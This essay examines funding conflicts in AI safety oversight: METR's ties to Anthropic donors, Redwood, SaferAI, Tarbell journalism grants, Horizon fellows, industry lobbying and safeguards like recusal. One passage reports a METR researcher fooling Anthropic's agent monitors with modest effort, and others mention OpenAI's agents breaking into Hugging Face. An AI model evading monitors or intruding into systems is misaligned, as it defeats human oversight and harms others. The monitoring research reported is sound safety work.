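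Bass alleges that METR depends on Anthropic. He writes that Moskovitz put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they make up most of the portfolio. Bass argues that because the foundation funds most of the organisations around METR, METR can't risk hurting Anthropic. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos reported the allegations without checking whether they were true.

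The replies Protos quotes are fairly narrow. Moskovitz answered, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This addresses personal enrichment, but Bass's complaint is about the foundation's budget. Alexander Berger wrote that the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient. Even if that is right, Coefficient mainly directs the couple's money, so it could still benefit if another of their nonprofits holds the shares.

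METR's own list of supporters is a better answer. It has more than a dozen names, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is on it, although Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. Bass's claim about the portfolio is also unproven. His $7.7 billion equals the value of a 0.8% stake in Anthropic, the top of the *Forbes* range, at the company's May valuation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't mention Anthropic by name.

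METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money and now Moskovitz's, and pooled funds run by Longview. Some money from people with a stake in Anthropic has therefore very probably reached METR, and gifts from Anthropic's employees could reach it through a pooled fund whose managers chose METR. METR doesn't say how much each supporter gave, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that its confidentiality levels cover, so an outsider can't work out what share of its funding comes from people with a stake in Anthropic.

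METR's financial incentive to protect Anthropic looks small, even on a generous estimate. Suppose a damning review cut Anthropic's value by 10% and cost the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's shares $1.2 billion. If the nonprofit spends 5% of its assets a year, it would have $60 million less to give each year. If METR somehow received 2% of that spending, it would lose $1.2 million a year. That loss would matter, but an evaluator could lose much more if other donors caught it protecting Anthropic.

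METR depends on the companies more directly for access. They give it what it calls a significant amount of free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator has to use a company's model to test it, so free tokens for evaluations are hard to object to. Free tokens for METR's other work are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. The companies can also withdraw access to unreleased models whenever they like, since no law requires them to provide it.

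METR's published reviews of Anthropic's work include criticism. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the company's evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

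A METR researcher also spent three weeks testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort". But METR included a caveat that an organisation wanting only to alarm people would have left out. It said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

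Bass could say that METR's criticisms add to the profitable alarm and that its reassurances protect the share price. Because his theory fits both criticism and reassurance, METR's reviews can't support it. They do count against the simpler suspicion that METR tells Anthropic what it wants to hear.

The terms of the reviews are a fair reason for doubt. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reader can't know whether METR wrote the first draft more gently because it knew about the veto. METR expects its later work with Anthropic to have different terms.

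The strongest case against METR's independence concerns its staff and its limited authority, not Moskovitz's shares. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would ordinarily be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A METR statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR has since gained much deeper access, but it still can't make Anthropic do anything.

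### Redwood and SaferAI

Redwood Research depends far more on one donor. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The essay reasonably treats this as a sign of fragility, but a charity that records a multi-year grant all at once can report almost no revenue in a later year without having lost a funder. Coefficient's $36 million arrived in 2025. Redwood's later investigation of the Hugging Face attack created a possible conflict of interest, because harsh findings about OpenAI could help its rival Anthropic, in which Redwood's main funder has an indirect interest. But OpenAI itself chose Redwood to investigate, and METR investigated the same incident.

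SaferAI grades twelve AI companies on 65 criteria for managing risk. Its founder, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the Campos and Schiff history. According to the essay, Tallinn is SaferAI's primary funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings, which would suit an investor in the company. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Honest graders would produce the same pattern if Anthropic were the best of a poor group. A second team with no link to Tallinn could check the ratings by grading the companies on the same published criteria.

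Some money comes from companies and donors together. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for research and is now run by an industry body, received money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. With this mix of funders, a researcher with one of its grants couldn't easily tell which of them she needed to please.

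### If AI shares fall

Because these donors hold stakes in AI companies, a fall in AI shares could cut safety budgets across the field at once, even if nobody is biased. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says nobody has accounted for this correlation. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

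Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, half of it in Anthropic and half in other companies, and spends 5% a year, or $1 billion. If Anthropic's shares fall by 60% and the others by 15%, it has $12.5 billion left and can spend $625 million. If it had held only the other companies' shares, it could still spend $850 million. A grantee that had hired staff expecting steady growth might have to lay them off when its grant next comes up for renewal.

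Adding donors wouldn't help if they all owned the same shares. If ten Anthropic employees each set up a separate grantmaker, the field would look much less concentrated on the Herfindahl index, but all ten would have less to give after a fall in the stock market. That risk is realistic, since the Nasdaq had already fallen more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to NPR.

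The harm from a fall in share prices would depend on its cause. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the danger would probably shrink too, and the field would need less money. But if cheaper competitors had taken Anthropic's customers, the danger might be just as great while the money to study it disappeared. The worst case would be an accident that frightened investors and cut the field's funding just when governments most needed independent experts.

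One argument for keeping the shares is what some effective altruists call mission hedging. If AI becomes powerful faster than expected, AI companies will probably be worth more, and a foundation that owns part of one will have more to spend when the danger is greatest. Selling its Anthropic shares would remove a foundation's conflict of interest and much of its exposure to a crash, but the foundation would lose this protection.

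## Paying for journalism, policy staff and campaigns

AI risk donors also pay for work that reaches voters and politicians, including news reporting, congressional staff and public campaigns. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that this money had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". He also relied on a count of more than $1 billion by Weiss-Blatt, who calls the movement "top down" and not grassroots.

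Sacks claims that donors paid people to warn about AI, that the warnings reached the public, that they worried people who would otherwise have been calm, and that the worry therefore isn't genuine. Grant records can establish the first claim but are little help with the others. They also don't show who controlled the work, which differs from case to case.

| What critics object to | Where the money comes from | Who picks the people | Who controls the content |
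|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center grants for articles | Mainly Coefficient | Outside judges, or Tarbell's staff if the judges disagree | The journalist and the newsroom |
| Tarbell Center fellowships | Mainly Coefficient | Tarbell | The host newsroom |
| Horizon fellowships in Washington | Open Philanthropy at first; its later share is not public | Horizon | The office where the fellow works |
| The "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Two nonprofits helped organise it, at least one of them with money from AI risk donors | AI company employees decided for themselves whether to sign | Signers accepted a fixed text and could add a comment |

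### Grants for newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes it as close to the AI safety movement. Tarbell plans to spend the $10 million on newsrooms, media ventures and series by the end of 2027. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will receive a separate $250,000.

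Tarbell also trains reporters. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*.

Tarbell says that donors have no say in the journalism, that its staff never see a story before publication, and that every funded article carries a disclosure. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, reports these rules but argues that choosing which pitches to fund is itself editorial power. It has a good point, because Tarbell could influence coverage without changing a word of any article by choosing reporters who were already interested in the dangers of AI. The host newsroom's power to reject bad articles doesn't make up for good ones that were never reported because nobody had the money.

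Dossier calculates that Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 per article, with some grants reaching $20,000. A newspaper fellowship in Washington state requires a salary of $62,000, so $7,600 would pay one of its reporters for about six and a half weeks. That is a normal length of time for an investigation, so the average payment is unremarkable for one, though it would be very generous for a short news story.

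The Washington fellowship also has a corporate donor with an interest in AI. Kent Reporter's *More details, and friction, around Washington news fellowship* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave $500,000, the largest donation so far to a programme that is expected to cost $10 million over five years. The organisers select candidates, newsrooms choose which one to hire, and the organisers promise not to influence coverage. Most of these reporters will cover local government, so Microsoft's opinions on AI will rarely matter. Tarbell's fellows, by contrast, write about AI, on which Tarbell's main funder has strong views, so Tarbell's choice of fellows matters more.

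Some newsrooms keep a reporter after the grant ends. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* reports that Tarbell supported Kai Williams's work at the newsletter until the newsletter hired him. Subscribers now pay his salary, so they evidently want his work, though they might never have seen it without the grant.

Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) tries to connect Tarbell's grants to particular stories. It objects that five of the first 11 episodes of *Machine Gods* covered a scandal over Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, who resigned in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later. Transformer, Tarbell's in-house publication, had called for him to resign. The payments are real, but *The Wall Street Journal* was reporting the same scandal, and a technology podcast would naturally cover it. The scandal also wasn't about whether AI is dangerous.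 The podcast's first episode, on rogue AI agents, is closer to what the donors care about, but by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and many reporters were covering the subject.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in government, which a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that more than a dozen of Horizon's AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

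Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it didn't select people for their belief in long-term AI risk or send them to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Applicants who read both statements might still have thought that mentioning an interest in these risks would help them.

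Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder wants particular policies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Some offices replied that senior staff supervise the fellows and that senators make their own decisions. Supervision helps, but a fellow who is the only person in an office who understands AI can influence a bill by choosing which experts to call. It also matters what fellows work on. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time.

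The clearest link between a donor's money and a politician's fear of AI is a think tank, RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. That month a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan for licensing AI developers, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

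RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already worried. Still, the episode supports a weaker version of Sacks's claim, that donors make sure politicians hear from people who take the danger seriously. Zwetsloot said Congress needed such people because it had too few experts of its own, and partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering it.

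### The letter and the resignation

On 28 July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (SmarterX, *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*). The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). When a GitHub user copied the list on the first day, it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI employees and 191 from Google employees (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

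The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited, calls the letter part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. The Review documents that Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

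The Review's evidence about Guidelight consists mostly of people's past jobs and donations. One of the group's leaders, Page Hedley, worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025. The Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but FTX had collapsed more than a year before Hedley arrived. The same method would also connect the Review to MIRI, because Thiel co-founded the Review and was an early donor to MIRI.

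None of this shows that anybody paid the signers. They already had salaries from the companies whose work they wanted to be able to slow, and many presumably owned shares. A nonprofit that sets up a website and collects signatures helps people state an opinion together, but that doesn't mean the opinion came from the nonprofit.

The Review's evidence of planning is better for Jacob Coxon, who announced in a post on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before the post. His account had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, shared the post within 15 minutes, so Calvin probably knew about it in advance. But people who leave a company to warn the public often speak to a newspaper first, and a warning can be sincere even if its publicity was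 planned. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* says Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares by leaving.

The Review also concedes that the effective altruists' recommendations might well reduce existential risk. It mainly objects that the people involved know each other and worked together without saying so. Readers may reasonably want to know about these ties, but hiding them is a much less serious charge than manufacturing the concern about existential risk.

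### Did the money make the public worry?

Sacks's comparison with China is less persuasive when other countries are included. The percentages he cited match those in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, which also gives 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. AI risk donors have concentrated on Washington and London, so their money can hardly explain why the Dutch are warier than Americans. The American figure had risen by four points since 2022, even though Open Philanthropy was expanding its grants for AI policy in those years.

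Concern later rose sharply. Fortune (2026) reports that polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opposition to data centres first became a majority view in February and March 2026. Coefficient had greatly increased its AI giving in 2025, so Sacks could argue that the money took a few months to work. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or their electricity bills without having heard of existential risk.

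The public's fears only partly match the donors'. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and job loss rather than the dangers that billionaires talk about. He also said that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented than she and Sacks suggest, and that using similar language doesn't prove they coordinate.

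Adelstein's first point was less true a year later. In a September 2026 poll by David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz, 80% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within ten years, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could" threaten humanity's survival. The word "could" made the second question easy to agree with, but a majority now shares at least a mild form of the donors' main worry.

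Donors probably deserve some of the credit or blame for that, because they had supported people who could explain the danger to reporters and politicians when interest suddenly grew. According to Mowshowitz, Congressman Greg Casar became worried after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But Shor found that AI gained as much importance to voters in the week after Coxon's post as it had in the previous year. If steady spending were the main cause, the rise would probably have been steadier. AI also still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. That would be a poor return on $1 billion of propaganda, though most of the money in Weiss-Blatt's count was never meant for persuasion.

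Some supporters of the cause doubt that warning of extinction is a good way to persuade people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends the democratic argument that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone.

Replying to Sacks, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. This answers the accusation that the donors hate technology, but it doesn't address Open Philanthropy's effect on opinion. Better evidence on the donors' influence would come from comparing readers' opinions in places where Tarbell put a fellow with opinions in similar places where it didn't. Tarbell could make the comparison fair by choosing at random among equally suitable newsrooms.

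Concern about AI could be justified even if donors had created all of it, so a critic who thinks people worry too much has to argue about AI itself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has disputed MIRI's fears since 2010, did so in a debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel thinks a superintelligence may well arrive at compassionate values even if it starts out "kind of nasty", though he admitted he had tried to convince himself of this and not quite succeeded. He leads SingularityNET, which has its own AI projects, so he has a stake in the question too.

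### Paid persuasion from the industry

The AI industry also spends money to change minds. Leading the Future, an election committee that opposes strict regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin, it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had over $20 million left. They spent $8.2 million of the $28.4 million opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, who lost. The money spent and the money left add up to far less than the $125 million that Leading the Future reportedly raised in 2025, so some of the $125 million may have been promised but not paid. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested.

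Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that another group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 elections with Sacks's blessing. Like the pledges from Anthropic's founders, this plan shouldn't be counted as money spent.

Committees that favour regulation also raised money. In October, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to support Scott Wiener, a California candidate. The AI industry is therefore funding some of the warnings about AI as well as some of the reassurance.

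Industry-linked groups may also pay people to post online. Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project, has investigated this several times. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to restrict chip sales to China.

In September, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examined the criticism of AI safety groups that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston used AI tools to help collect over 10,000 posts from X and sort them into nine kinds of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Every kind became more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people connected with the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or groups such as Leading the Future. Others,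 including some on the left, had no known ties to the industry.

Johnston's method has a similar weakness to the Stanford Review's. He found the accounts by searching for people who made these arguments, and a post seen more than 170 million times would draw a burst of criticism without any planning. He accepts that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, and says the accusation of a paid campaign applies to both sides. His data show that people with a stake in the industry joined in heavily, but not that anyone directed them.

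Model Republic's later investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* has firmer evidence. It traced links posted by over 80 influencers through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose contracts promise to pay creators for actions such as clicks. At least two dozen of the campaigns concerned AI, and most of those favoured the industry or opposed regulation. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and to Andreessen's firm.

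For most of the other campaigns, Model Republic had to infer who the client was. Some of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, who also publishes Dossier, the newsletter that attacked Tarbell's grants. The secret payments don't discredit opposition to AI regulation, because many people who dislike regulation formed that view independently of Urban Legend. Tarbell's grants are an even weaker reason to dismiss alarm about AI risk, because Tarbell requires its journalists to disclose the money.

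In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including Encode and The Midas Project. The subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, sought information about the groups' funding and any contact with Musk. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Sacks separately suggested that some safety groups were acting in their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. The groups called such allegations an attempt to intimidate them.

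OpenAI had some reason to ask, because a plaintiff who secretly funded apparently independent critics could mislead a court. But an indirect connection to Musk is easy to find and proves little. He was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which has since supported Encode, but Buterin gave the institute far more. The legal costs of such questions are also harder on a small nonprofit, which might have to pay lawyers with money meant for salaries, than on OpenAI, which can easily afford them.

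### The charge that extinction talk helps AI companies

Sacks thinks fear of extinction hurts the AI industry, but critics on the left think it helps by distracting people from harm that AI already does. The law professor Ryan Calo made this case in Undark in 2023, after company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. He wrote that it costs a company less to talk about a hypothetical threat than to deal with bias, surveillance or lost jobs, and that a product powerful enough to end the world sounds worth buying. Calo thought most of the signers were sincerely worried.

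Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and only the people who build the systems seem able to control them. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, then praised voluntary rules in the same speech. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, whose *Position Paper* is milder. In it, the group says it takes long-term risks seriously but doesn't want artificial general intelligence to be the only focus.

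Many people who worry about extinction don't work for AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's reply cites a survey of researchers, mostly academics, and says over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey's own summary puts the share at 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded, but even 38% is far too many researchers for a corporate plot to explain. The blog also points out that several company founders expressed these fears before they had companies to promote.

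The companies' behaviour also fits the theory badly. In 2023 and 2024, the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly dismissed or avoided the subject of extinction, although their companies had as much to gain from hype as anyone. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic risks. The theory better fits a company such as Anthropic, which sells itself partly on its caution. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". Days after Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. But an investor might also hear that as a warning that the company would grow more slowly.

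Whatever the companies' motives, talk of extinction could still crowd out concern about present harms because, as Calo points out, money and attention are finite. But the extra attention to extinction might come from people who would otherwise have read about something unrelated to AI, and it might lead some of them to read about bias as well.

The policies of the time don't suggest much crowding out. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside more extreme dangers. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates systems used in hiring and credit decisions. The strongest counterexample is Britain's summit in November 2023, where three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. The organisers said governments could better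 handle harms such as discrimination through national laws and existing international talks.

Google searches for most of the best-known critics of AI's present harms, and for most of their organisations, were at least as common after the spring of 2023 as before it. This is weak evidence that talk of extinction didn't draw attention away from them, because interest in AI was growing generally and they might have gained even more attention without that talk.

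Funding for work on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. By one count, this was over four times what Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety that year, though the foundations set no deadline for spending the money.

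Distraction is more plausible inside Congress, where time is scarcer than money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that people in Washington feared they would get "one shot" at AI before lawmakers moved on. A Horizon fellow gives a senator's office an extra staff member, but the senator has no more time for AI. If the fellow fills that time with meetings about engineered viruses, somebody who wants to talk about biased hiring software may have to wait. Members of Congress still introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, but passing a bill takes far more of a senator's time than introducing one.

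## Safeguards and other ways to pay for the work

Funders and grantees have adopted several rules to limit the influence of money on their judgement. A rule that removes one bad incentive often creates another, and some rules that would help are rarely adopted.

### Publishing grants and shareholdings

Publishing grants makes it harder for a funder to favour its friends unnoticed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists its recommendations. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, with exceptions where publication could create safety risks, such as for a grantee in a sensitive political environment. This is reasonable, though outsiders can't check how often Coefficient makes such exceptions. But publication can discourage a grantmaker from funding a good project that would be easy to ridicule in the press.

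Grantees can publish their income too. Epoch AI lists gifts of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in listed amounts since 2022, or about 96%. Publishing these figures shows readers how much Epoch depends on Coefficient, but doesn't reduce that dependence. METR names its supporters without giving amounts, so readers can't make the same calculation.

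Disclosure is weaker for donors' shares. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* bars staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but it applies only to staff, so it doesn't require Coefficient to say in grant announcements that its main donors' nonprofit holds shares in Anthropic. A better rule would require Coefficient to state the latest value of that holding beside every grant for work that assesses Anthropic. But a donor who disliked the attention might start giving anonymously.

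Epoch discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most, which is the mission hedging argument on a small scale. But the shares also give Epoch, which measures AI progress, a slight financial interest in its measurements looking good to investors.

### Recusal in a small field

Coefficient requires the staff who investigate grants to list family members, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially, wherever these might overlap with their grants. They must update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend disclosing the overlap to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is therefore wrong to say that the field has no such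 safeguards. The policy also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, which Karnofsky did at OpenAI in 2017.

However, the policy is designed for ties between staff and applicants. It would apply to a grantmaker who wanted to fund her brother, but not to a grantee whose findings could lower the value of the donors' shares. Coefficient's staff could not remove that conflict by recusing themselves.

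Smaller funders have been more relaxed about recusal. The LTFF's draft policy, *Request for feedback draft of a COI policy for the long term*, said that relatively few conflicts should stop a grant or exclude a fund member, and promised to be very open about conflicts instead. It would still exclude a member who had been in a romantic relationship with an applicant within the past year. *COI policies for grantmakers*, a comparison from 2023, suggests that friends and housemates should disclose the tie but needn't step aside. It notes that people often know most about the projects they are close to, and proposes letting them share what they know without voting.

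That compromise suits a field with so few full-time grantmakers, where the colleague who takes over may know much less about the project or may also be a friend of the applicant. Coefficient openly considers how many other reviewers are available. A grantmaker who is friends with an applicant could therefore have to step aside in a well-staffed area but only disclose the friendship in a neglected one, where one person's opinion already matters most. Paying university researchers to review such grants would help, but it would slow decisions.

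### Refusing money from AI companies

METR refuses money from AI companies, and according to Longterm Wiki (2026), the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has refused corporate donations since 2022. Refusing such money removes the most obvious reason to please a company, but it leaves an organisation with fewer other funders to turn to if a donor drops it.

Transformer quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. A nonprofit that accepted such gifts could hire more people than METR and might therefore seem the more capable reviewer. Anthropic's rule against reviewers with a financial interest in the company will favour the less independent organisation unless the rule also covers gifts from Anthropic's staff.

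Epoch takes the opposite approach from METR. It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and lists these clients publicly. Before accepting a contract, it considers whether it will control what it publishes, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Editorial control stops a client from rewriting a report, but the client can still hire someone else next time.

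### Longer grants and a reason to stop

Longer grants give a funder fewer chances to reward alarm. In the earlier example, where funders renew worried researchers' grants more often than other people's, one-year grants raise the share of researchers who are worried from 30% to 83% after six years. With three-year grants, the funder makes only two renewal decisions in that time, and the share reaches 49%. Because each decision would matter more, the funder might become choosier, which would reduce the gain. A team doing poor work would also keep its money for longer.

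An organisation could also say in advance what evidence would lead it to close. METR's published mission is to provide evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well precautions work. The mission does not include a result that would make METR unnecessary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, a goal that can never be completed.

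METR has asked AI companies for something similar. It prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measurements of what their models can do, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. A risk organisation could make a similar promise to scale back its work. For example, a group that tests for deception could agree to disband its testing team if outside testers with full access found no serious deception in any leading model for three years running.

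Such a promise would make it harder for the group to keep moving to new problems, as the river charity could move from lead to mercury. But it would also give the group a reason to choose a condition that could never be met, or to find one small deception in the third year. A donor could reduce the temptation by guaranteeing staff a year's pay if the group closed for the agreed reason. For the invented organisation with eight staff, that would cost at most $1.2 million, its whole annual budget, and the donor would save that amount every year afterwards.

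Outside critics could help decide whether the condition had been met. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest paid for opposing arguments once, but a critic on salary could keep checking. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations, partly so that others can test and challenge the company's policy proposals. Critics who hope for another grant have a reason to be gentle, so it would be better for someone other than the organisation under review to choose and pay them.

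### Government money

Britain has the largest government programme. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at about £66 million and its American equivalent's at $10 million. In 2025, Coefficient gave about forty times the American institute's budget to AI risk work. In October 2026, the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

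AISI spends most of its money on its own staff and testing, but it also gives grants. Its main fund for outside researchers, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the fund shortlisted 101 and chose 60, with £27 million available, an average of £450,000 per project. A separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

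AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a sponsor to help improve the proposal, which a panel independent of the sponsors then assesses. At Coefficient, the staff member who helps shape a project may also argue for it. Many of the Alignment Project's recipients would still have jobs if AI turned out to be safe. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, could go back to other economics if they concluded that the problem was small.

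The selection effect remains, though, because the programme, like Open Philanthropy's call for safety research, mainly attracts people who already take misaligned systems seriously. The terms also exclude some of the people donors support. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says it normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new nonprofit would need at least a month's costs in the bank, and more if a report or payment was late.

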